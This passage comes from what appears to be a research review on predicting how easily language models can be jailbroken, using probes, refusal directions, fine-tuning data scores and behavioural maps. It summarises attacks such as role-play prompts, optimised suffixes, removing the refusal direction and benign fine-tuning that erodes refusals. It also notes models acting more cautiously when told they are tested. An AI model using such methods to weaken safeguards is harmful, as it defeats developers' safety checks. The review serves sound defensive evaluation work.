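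Even so, the size of the drop in the signal did not predict how well an attack worked. A poem-based attack caused some of the largest drops but had an ASR of only 30% to 63% across four models. A role-play attack on Qwen 1.5 14B caused a smaller drop but had an ASR of 96%. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse, for example because its training to follow instructions overrides its tendency to refuse.

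These findings are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues. A general push away from jailbreaks could block many attacks, even if the success of any one attack also depends on features that other attacks lack. But a predictor would need those specific features to identify which attacks will work.

### What harmfulness probes pick up

Probes that only have to detect harmful intent have an easier task, but many also fail on unfamiliar prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was around 99% on other prompts from the same sets but often fell sharply on new sets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 99.5% to 41.7% when tested on the harmful requests in AdvBench.

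Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned the form of the prompts instead of their meaning. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

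These failures are partly due to the probes' training data. If every harmful example comes from one dataset and every harmless example from another, a probe can succeed by learning any difference between the datasets. The models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench.

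A stricter test is to train a detector on several datasets and evaluate it on one it has not seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used this method and, according to Luo and colleagues, found that ordinary tests overstate AUROC by 0.08 to 0.165. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each prompt with an instruction asking the model to classify it, which raised average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 0.04. Meaningless labels such as "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

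Poorly matched thresholds may also explain some of the apparent collapse. When Luo and colleagues moved their harmfulness score from BeaverTails to WildJailbreak, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, which is still useful. A threshold meant to flag 1% of safe prompts caught only 3% of the harmful ones, whereas one suited to the new prompts would have caught 25%.

Where in the prompt researchers read the activations also matters. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain prompts and read them at the last token. They caught about 95% of plain harmful requests on each of three models, but only 64% to 87% of the same kind of requests inside jailbreak templates. When Doda could locate the original request in a missed prompt, the probe always detected it there, but the signal had faded by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak,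 but also every safe prompt in XSTest. A model of how activations change over the whole prompt caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the safe prompts. The study tested only the detection of harmful requests, and a detected request might have failed to jailbreak the model anyway.

The detector that Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Intermediate Layers Know* has a similar limit. At each token, it estimates the entropy, or uncertainty, of a middle layer's prediction of the next token. In Llama and Qwen, entropy tended to fall more steadily over harmful prompts than over harmless ones, while in Gemma it tended to rise. The detector's score is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction associated with harmful prompts. That direction must be chosen for each model, but the detector needs no other training on labelled examples.

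The mean AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts was 0.941 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 on Gemma 7B. It fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 respectively against the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in style. These values are below 0.5, so the JailbreakBench harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built and not whether it is harmful. They also state that they did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer, so none of these AUROCs measures susceptibility.

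### From single prompts to a whole model

The most direct way to estimate a model's susceptibility from single prompts is to predict each prompt's chance of success and average the predictions. If the predictions for 1,000 attack prompts average 0.27, the predicted ASR on that set is 27%. This works only if the predictions are calibrated, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. None of the success predictors above has been shown to be calibrated on a new attack set, and the results of Kirch and colleagues suggest that each attack family would need its own labelled examples.

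Harmfulness scores are a poor basis for comparing models. Luo and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless BeaverTails prompts about equally well in all five models they examined, with AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.982. Yet Mistral answered 68% of the plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, while Llama and Qwen each answered 5%. The models apparently differed much less in how well they recognised harm than in how often they answered harmful requests. This is a reason to check any measure of recognition against models' actual responses. It doesn't refute N-GLARE, which also measures how a model distinguishes refusing from complying.

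Scores for known prompts also do not bound worst-case robustness, because an attacker can look for prompts that the scores miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe that had an AUROC of 0.93 on plain prompts but blocked none of the prompts from an attack adapted to it.

A classifier trained on attack outcomes uses labels collected from one model under one set of conditions. A developer who retrains the model or changes its system prompt would have to run new attacks to check whether the predictions still hold.

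## What the training data reveals: refusal wording and fine-tuning sets

Training a classifier on attack outcomes requires attacking a finished model first, but training data is available before the model is trained. If developers could use that data to predict how easily a model could be jailbroken, they could change the data before paying for a training run, without needing any attacks. Researchers have looked at two kinds of data: the refusals that teach a model to decline harmful requests, and the examples that companies later use to adapt a finished model to a task (fine-tuning).

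### Refusals that begin the same way

Many refusals in training data open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets suggests that this repetition may explain why refusals depend on a few directions, and tests the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

The explanation concerns the first token of the refusal. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. If a training example has a refusal that opens with token r, training pushes the final activations in the direction

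w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the stored vector for token k and p_k is the probability the model currently gives that token. The first term is the same for every refusal that opens with r. If all refusals open with "I", training pushes the activations for requests about weapons, fraud and malware in much the same direction, unless the second term varies a lot between prompts. The model may then come to control refusal mainly along that direction.

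Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Suppose a table of numbers has one row per training example. A standard decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, which measures how strongly the rows extend along it. With σ₁ as the largest singular value, the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

It is 1 if all the rows lie along a single direction, and 4 if they extend equally along four.

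For the opening tokens, finding the stable rank only takes counting. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its opening token and 0 everywhere else. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are the numbers of refusals that open with each token. These numbers add up to the total number of refusals, N, so

stable rank = N / (number of refusals with the most common opening)

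If 80 of 100 refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 100/80 = 1.25, whether the other 20 share a second opening or are all different. With four equally common openings, it is 100/25 = 4. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset therefore barely changes the stable rank.

A developer could calculate this number without running a model, but it describes only the training targets, not their effect on the model. To study the effect, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and calculated the training signal at each layer. More openings generally raised the signal's stable rank, but not in proportion, so the number of openings predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. At layer 7, near the middle of the model, the signal's stable rank ranged from about half to almost twice that of the opening tokens.

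Labunets also measured how one small training step on a refusal's first token changed the activations. On sets of 60 prompts, these changes had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. Their main direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first token seems to explain part but not all of that direction.

### Varied openings and attacks on the weights

To test the effect of wording more directly, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each version used the same questions, but its refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used about equally often. For each version, Labunets took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions and removed its refusal direction. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the direction eliminated fewer refusals.

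Over the whole training run, the refusal rate fell by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, that is 22 fewer refusals compared with 15 fewer, a small difference to rely on. The gap also depends on when in training it is measured, because the fall was largest in a short period around the time the refusal rate first peaked.

The evidence from models that Labunets did not fine-tune is weaker. Among sets of prompts that OLMo already refused, removing the refusal direction had a slightly smaller effect on sets with a higher stable rank. But these sets contained different prompts, so their topics might explain the difference. The copies of OLMo that its developer published from several stages of training don't fit the pattern well. The copy from the first stage of refusal training had about the same stable rank as the later ones, but removing its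 refusal direction had a much smaller effect, so something other than stable rank must explain that difference.

Even a firm link would be only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Labunets tested no prompt-only attacks, and the Llama 2 models showed that a model's resistance to prompts can differ from its resistance to editing. The study also covers only one small model family, in English, and its mathematics applies to training by imitation, not to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

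### Scoring fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when all the training examples are harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. The selected examples were disproportionately lists and mathematics questions, so a filter for harmful content would probably not have removed them.

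Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, try to identify damaging examples before fine-tuning. They start with harmful requests, each paired with one safe and one unsafe answer, and run three open models on them. In each model, they select the three layers that most affect refusal. They then find the 16 main directions in those layers' activations for the safe answers, and another 16 for the unsafe answers. These define a safe subspace and an unsafe subspace. For a training example with activations h, alignment with a subspace is

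φ = (length of h's projection onto the subspace)² / (length of h)²

Alignment runs from 0 to 1. The example's risk score is its alignment with the unsafe subspace minus its alignment with the safe one, averaged over the three models. If the differences in the three models are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the risk score is 0.1.

To test the score, Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned four other models on the rest. The table shows each model's ASR on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The "best earlier filter" also removes 20% of the examples.

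| Model | All of Alpaca | Random 20% removed | Best earlier filter | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 76.0% | 70.2% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.3% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.8% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.3% | 18.1% | 11.5% |

The score identifies damaging examples, even for models that weren't used to calculate it, but it needs both subspaces. On Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, a filter based only on alignment with the unsafe subspace left Qwen3 4B with an ASR of 46.4%, higher than the 42.5% without a filter. Filtering with the full score reduced it to 16.1%.

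These results show how well the score works as a filter, but Wu and colleagues do not use it to predict ASR. A score could pick out the worst fifth of a dataset and still rank the rest poorly. A separate method with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), uses a similar idea, scoring examples by how far they shift a model's activations along a direction associated with compliance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested a whole ranking of examples, scored using changes in a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and used the resulting weight changes to define a danger direction and a safety direction. They then calculated how a single training step on each example would change the weights, and scored the example by how much more closely that change follows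 the danger direction than the safety direction.

Next, they took five groups of 1,000 examples from different points in the ranking and fine-tuned a separate model on each. These are the ASRs on a set of harmful questions after fine-tuning on Dolly examples:

| Risk group | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71.3% | 79.8% | 45.3% |
| Second | 29.5% | 57.3% | 14.7% |
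| Middle | 10.2% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Lowest | 2.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The ASR fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings, which combined two versions of the score, two datasets and three models. With five other scores, this happened in only 2 of 30. This is the best evidence that ordinary training examples can be ranked by the damage they will do. But small choices in the calculation matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues did not correct for the size of each weight change, examples with short answers tended to score too high, and the middle group did the most damage.

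The ranking also carried over to other models better than the attack success rates (ASRs) did. When Wang and colleagues ranked examples with Qwen3 8B and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR still fell at every step, but only from 79.6% to 28.0%. With the two models swapped, it fell from 42.6% to 1.6%. A low score from one model therefore does not guarantee that an example is safe for another.

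The benchmarks in these two studies consist largely of plain harmful requests, so a high ASR means the model has mostly stopped refusing, even without a jailbreak. Reddy and colleagues also tested jailbreaks. They used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning dataset, by how closely each one's training signal matched that of known unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned three models on the full dataset and on a version without the top-scoring 20%. Against an attack that optimizes a string added to the end of each request, filtering reduced the ASR from 47.7% to 37% on Qwen3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% on OLMo 2 1B. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the ASRs were 47.3%, 39% and 46% respectively, so the training signal contained information that was hard to see in the text.

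These reductions are much smaller than those for plain requests, although the models, datasets and scores also differ. After filtering, the attack still worked on at least about a third of requests. The removed examples more often included arithmetic told as a story and failed attempts to run code, but Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the damage.

### Properties of whole datasets

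It would be simpler to judge a dataset by overall properties, such as its similarity to the data that taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that refusals are more fragile when the two sets are alike. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B to refuse, using the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later fine-tuning task, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. Before fine-tuning, all three had an attack success rate of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% with the most similar examples, 41.3% with the random ones and 39.7% with the least similar.

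That order fits the theory, but other results fit it less well. With 1,000 safety examples, the random selection had the highest ASR, 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar examples and 45.3% for the least similar. The random selection should fall between the other two, so differences of several points may be noise. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, the version with the 5,000 least similar safety examples did slightly worse than the one with the most similar. The largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues emphasize, 10.3 points, comes from a test that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Using all 7,774 safety examples gave an ASR of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than any selection of 5,000. A developer would probably gain more from adding safety data than from choosing it by similarity.

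Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for links between ASR and eight kinds of dataset feature, including length, vocabulary, sentiment and toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and measured its average ASR under three attacks:

| Fine-tuning data | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
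| Legal | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| First harmful set | 42.5% |
| Second harmful set | 61.7% |

The harmful datasets raised ASR far more than the others, which a person could have predicted by reading them. The four ordinary datasets differ by less than 2 points, which leaves little variation for the features to explain. With more features than the six datasets, some features will correlate strongly with ASR by chance. The general instruction set also had 52,002 examples and the cybersecurity set only 476, so it is hard to separate the effect of content from that of size.

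### Forecasting behaviour before training

Researchers have also studied whether training data will make a model misbehave in other ways, such as by deceiving or flattering users. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour.

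Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. On a balanced set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time. A more structured forecaster did better, with an AUROC of 0.801 on five models and a group of datasets that were all absent from its training data. It uses a language model to investigate each dataset and write a report on its harmful patterns. It then scores how strongly those patterns push towards the misbehaviour in question and towards misbehaviour in general. It combines these scores with how often that misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it.

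The system's forecasts are useful but far from precise. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), compared with 0.134 for the system. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected the outcomes more than the choice of model did. However, they had designed many of the datasets to cause misbehaviour and others to be harmless, so the data varied more than the datasets most companies choose between. The system predicts only whether misbehaviour will increase, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show whether a similar system could forecast jailbreaks.

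Other researchers use persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as being evil. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier work found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along such a vector and how strongly the model showed the trait. That work also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines the vectors with training signals to identify the responsible data more accurately. A similar projection onto a refusal direction might flag data that weakens refusals. But being easy to jailbreak is not the same as having a trait such as being evil, since an otherwise well-behaved model might still comply with a harmful request framed as role-play.

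### Safety-Net

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines Safety-Net, a measure intended to capture what safety training has achieved. It is the difference between the average unsafe scores of two hypothetical models. One is optimized purely for unsafe answers. The other is the safe model after further training that pushes it towards unsafe answers while keeping it close to where it started. A large difference means that the original safety training still limits how unsafe the second model's answers become.

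Nobody can calculate this directly, so Beetham and colleagues prove an upper limit. If U is an answer's unsafe score and S its safe score, then

Safety-Net ≤ max(U − S) − min(U − S)

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible answers. If safety training rewarded exactly the same answers as the unsafe goal, U would equal S and the limit would be zero. However, an upper limit cannot show that a model is safe. A high limit leaves room for a large margin of safety, but the true margin could still be small.

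To estimate the limit, Beetham and colleagues automatically generated ten variations of each of 104 harmful requests. They measured how readily a model began its answer by agreeing, and took the gap between the most and least effective variations. Models with larger gaps tended to have lower ASRs under three attacks. Llama 2 7B had a large gap and was hard to jailbreak, while Falcon 7B had a small gap and was easy to jailbreak. But Pythia 7B had a fairly large gap despite being one of the easier models to jailbreak, and the estimates varied between runs. A model that was equally unwilling to agree whatever the prompt would also have a small gap, so the estimate could be misleading for it.

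Beetham and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and suggest that developers could use the measure during safety training. Developers would still need attack prompts, because the estimate is based on those prompts and the finished model's probabilities. It doesn't use the training data.

### The same data in different models

The strongest evidence against predicting susceptibility from data alone is that the same data can affect models very differently. After fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, the four models that Wu and colleagues tested had HarmBench attack success rates from 31.1% to 76.0%. Earlier training may explain part of this range, since Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the models they came from.

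The training method matters too. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on its highest-risk examples by training only a small set of added weights, the ASR was 41% to 71%, depending on the dataset and the version of the score. When they trained all the weights, at a tenth of the learning rate, it was 10.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar result by Drake and Eberstadt. Training a small set of added weights on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, but training all the model's weights on the same data did not.

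None of these methods estimates a model's susceptibility from data alone. Counting refusal openings requires no model, but so far the counts have been linked only to attacks that edit activations. Scoring fine-tuning examples requires at least one model, and the scores predict which data will do more damage, not the final ASR. To predict the final ASR, a developer would also need to know how easily the original model can be jailbroken and how strongly it reacts to fine-tuning, and developers currently have to run attacks to measure both. Removing high-risk examples doesn't guarantee any level of worst-case robustness either, because the model keeps the weaknesses it already had.

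Predicting the direction of change is still useful to a company that has tested a model thoroughly and now wants to fine-tune it. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, so such a company could compare several candidate datasets before training on any of them.

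## Predicting a model's weakness from a few of its answers

Scoring training examples can show which data will weaken a model, but not how easy the model was to jailbreak to begin with. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) estimate this by comparing a few of the model's answers with those of models that testers have already attacked. The method needs neither weights nor training data. Predictors that need either, such as N-GLARE, should therefore be judged by whether they predict susceptibility better.

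### Placing models on a map

Every model answers the same questions, and a separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar content get similar vectors. For two models that have answered m questions, the distance between them is

D = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / m)

where d₁ is the distance between their two answers to the first question, and so on. If they answered two questions and their answers were 0.3 and 0.4 apart, D is about 0.35.

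Helm and colleagues then place each model on a map, usually with eight dimensions, so that the distances between models match these values of D as closely as possible. They predict a new model's ASR from the ASRs of the models nearest to it. If its five nearest neighbours have ASRs of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the prediction is 50%. The new model's position depends only on the text of its answers, so nobody has to judge them, but someone must already have attacked the neighbours and judged the results.

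The researchers sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and kept the 79 models that returned few errors. Each prompt was the final message of a longer attack conversation, sent on its own, and 254 of the prompts were harmless questions that resembled harmful ones in style. One judge looked for 30 refusal phrases and counted nearly every answer without one as a success. The other, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether answers to 493 of the prompts gave real help with the request. The average attack success rate was 51.3% with the first judge and 22.6% with the second, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

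The overall ASR seems to include the harmless prompts. If so, a model that refused every attack and answered every harmless prompt would still have an ASR of about 10% under the first judge.

### How much the map adds

In the main test, Helm and colleagues repeatedly treated 50 models as known and tried to identify which of the other 29 were in the most susceptible quarter. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged models that are in that quarter, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25. With 50 prompts per new model, about 98% fewer than the full set, the map alone scored 0.87. A combined predictor scored 0.94.

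The combined predictor also uses the ASR on the sampled prompts themselves:

prediction = α × (sampled ASR) + (1 − α) × (map's prediction)

Helm and colleagues chose α, the weight on the sampled ASR, by testing different values on the known models. The average α was 11% with one prompt. With 50 prompts, it was 73% in the first version of the paper and 84% in the revised version. At 84%, a sampled ASR of 60% and a map prediction of 40% would combine into a prediction of about 57%. So the headline result of 0.94 came mostly from attacking each new model 50 times and counting the successes.

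The errors in predicted ASR show this more clearly. The table compares each predictor's average error with that of the sampled ASR alone, using the refusal-phrase judge:

| Prompts | Map alone | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 points better | 4.9 points better |
| 10 | 0.6 points worse | 2.2 points better |
| 50 | 4.7 points worse | 0.2 points better |

The map helps most with five prompts or fewer, when direct sampling is very noisy. If a model's true ASR is 50%, the ASR measured from five prompts has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 prompts. More prompts also make the map more accurate, but its estimate still relies on the nearest known model, whose ASR may differ.

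The map did better with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its area under the curve was 0.59 with five prompts, 0.68 with ten and 0.79 with 50, compared with 0.41, 0.51 and 0.76 for direct sampling. This may be because successes were rarer with this judge, so a few attempts often produced none, which left many models tied.

There is also a theoretical argument for the map. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, proved that, under certain assumptions, predicting from the nearest neighbour beats direct sampling once there are enough known models. The main assumption is that scores change smoothly across the map, so that two models a distance x apart differ in score by at most γx, for some constant γ. If the nearest known model is δ away, and each position on the map is wrong by at most c, the prediction is wrong by at most

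γ(δ + 2c)

Adding more varied models reduces δ, and sampling more answers to each question reduces c. Adding known models does not improve direct sampling of the same few questions.

But the proof does not give the number of models required, and with 50 known models, direct sampling was already slightly better at ten prompts. The smoothness assumption can also fail. If two models answer the sampled questions alike but only one was trained against role-play attacks, they will be close together on the map but have quite different ASRs.

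### A simpler model from test theory

Helm and colleagues also compared the map with a standard method for scoring exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In its one-parameter form, the Rasch model, the chance that a prompt jailbreaks a model is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's general susceptibility and b is how hard it is for the prompt to succeed. If θ and b are equal, the chance is 50%. If b is higher by 2, it is about 12%. Results from known models provide b for every prompt, a few judged answers from the new model provide θ, and the formula then gives an expected ASR over the full set. This corrects for luck in the choice of prompts, since three successes with prompts that rarely work are worse news than three with prompts that usually do.

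With ten or more judged answers, the Rasch model beat the map alone. It uses only whether each attack worked, not what the answers say, so correcting for difficulty helped more than the map's extra information about wording. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe predicted scores on ordinary benchmarks from 16 questions, the better method depended on the subject. The Rasch model had a smaller average error in mathematics (6.5 points compared with 8.2), but the map was better for law, medicine and translation.

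The Rasch model is also a fairly weak representative of test theory, because it assumes that all prompts separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on answers from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, and the data contradicted it on all eight. They used a two-parameter model instead, which multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value a for each prompt. (They score safe answers as successes, so their θ measures safety.) If P is the chance that a model passes, the information a prompt provides about that model is

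a² P(1 − P)

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information if the model has an even chance of passing, but only 0.19 if the chance is 95%. A tester can therefore learn more from each new prompt by choosing it based on the model's answers so far. With about ten prompts chosen this way, the error in predicted scores on three benchmarks was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random prompts. The advantage mostly disappeared by 50 prompts. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* to approximate the full rankings on several benchmarks with at least 80% fewer questions.

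Most of these benchmarks use plain requests or multiple-choice questions, so the savings might differ for jailbreaks. Helm and colleagues chose their prompts at random, and choosing them more carefully would probably improve both direct sampling and the map.

### Prediction from harmless questions

Helm and colleagues also built a separate map from each category of prompt, with 70 prompts per map, and used it to predict ASR in the other categories. Prompts about adult content gave the best predictions and prompts about hacking the worst. With either judge, the harmless questions predicted ASR about as well as the median harmful category. The researchers conclude that the map captures a model's general behaviour more than its weakness on particular topics, and that testers may not need harmful prompts to profile a new model.

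Answers to the "harmless" questions may predict attack success rate because models differ in their general tendency to comply. These questions resembled harmful ones, so a cautious model might refuse them by mistake and also refuse more attacks. The experiment doesn't show that questions about cooking or history would predict it equally well.

Other studies disagree about how strong this tendency is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless lookalikes, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and how often they refused harmless questions. But across 21 open models, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and answering toxic ones harmfully.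 On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B rarely did either, while Airavata 7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

The studies may disagree partly because they define failure differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count an answer as a failure only if its content is unsafe, so a model can engage with a toxic prompt and still pass. Several of their models also had almost no failures, which leaves little variation to correlate. A general tendency to comply probably exists, but it explains only part of the difference between models. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of the eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in models' abilities, compared with 77% for three factors.

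The map may also work by identifying related models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits were more stable within model families than between them, and answers to almost any question could reveal a model's family. Family membership can't explain all of the map's success, because most of the category maps predicted ASR better than the average ASR of other models from the same provider did. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that models that represent harmless prompts similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which suggests a link deeper than shared family.

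### One model with 100 system prompts

A method based on a model's answers automatically accounts for the system prompt. To test this, Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 100 different system prompts. Some contained explicit safety rules, while others set a tone, a role or a subject area. The model's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across these prompts.

The combined predictor again beat both the map and direct sampling. Its area under the precision-recall curve for finding the most susceptible quarter was 0.62 with five prompts, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. These results are lower than the 0.94 for separate models, but a company with hundreds of versions of one chatbot could still use the method to decide which to test fully.

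The researchers also used the maps to choose defences. For each of a few models, they looked for the example of a refused attack that worked best when placed before each prompt. Using the example chosen for whichever of these models was nearest on the map reduced ASR by about 2 points more than using one chosen for a model from the same provider. In the revised paper, the p-value for this difference is 0.068 with the usual eight-dimensional map, so it could be chance, although maps with fewer dimensions gave clearer results. Across the 100 system prompts, the nearest choice reduced ASR by only 1.1 points more than a random one.

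### Dependence on earlier attacks

The map reduces the testing a new model needs only if someone has already attacked other models, including some like the new one. Helm and colleagues split their models at random, so a new model often had relatives among the known ones. Helm, Johnson and Priebe used a stricter test on ordinary benchmarks, leaving out whole model families. With a single question, the map's average error was 9.0 points in law and 11.7 in medicine, hardly better than the 9.3 and 13.1 from always guessing the known models' average. In mathematics, the map did much better than that guess, with an error of 14.7 points compared with 23.4.

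Known results may be easier to pool than this suggests. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extended the map to models that answered different questions by comparing their answers to similar questions. With one question per task, this cut the average error on one group of benchmarks from 17.1 points to 13.7. With eight questions per task, direct sampling alone had a smaller error than either map, much as it did for jailbreaks. They have not tested the extension on jailbreaks.

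Averaging neighbours also can't produce an ASR below that of the lowest neighbour, so a model more resistant than all the known ones will look weaker than it is. Sampling the model directly helps little. If 0.3% of attacks succeed, as with the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest, 50 attempts will all fail about 86% of the time.

A model might also behave differently during a short test than in normal use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. A check for unlikely patterns of answers detected 90% of cases in which the model was cautious about only one type of harm, but only 35% of cases in which it was cautious about everything. Comparing the results with the same model's earlier scores detected 84% of the cases of general caution, but this method can't be used on a new model, which has no earlier scores.

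The main limit is that Helm and colleagues predict average ASR only on a fixed set of known prompts, each of which is just the last message of an attack designed to build up over several turns. They did not leave out an attack technique and try to predict its success. Testers would have to try a new attack family on at least some of the known models before using the map to predict its success on others.

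## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that taking more samples hardly helps to measure them. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance, 100,000 samples have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of including it. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the chance of a rare output directly, using the model's activations or a search for inputs that cause it. They have also measured how close a set of failed attacks came to working and extrapolated to a much larger number of attacks.

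### The chance of one rare token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduced the problem to a simple case. They specified a distribution of inputs exactly, so that a program could draw from it, and had the model always choose its most likely next token. For a target token t, they wanted to know

q = Pr[the model's top token is t, for a random input]

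The target token stands in for a harmful output. Wu and Hilton studied failures that are rare on the specified inputs because they can become much more common when the inputs change, for example when someone starts attacking the model.

The models were transformers, the design behind most language models, with only one, two or four layers. They were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which gave a reference value for each probability. The tokens in each input were drawn independently, so the inputs did not resemble ordinary prompts.

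### Recombining activations

A model's final activations give each token a score, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition, one of Wu and Hilton's methods, builds new activations out of observed ones to estimate how often the target token would score highest.

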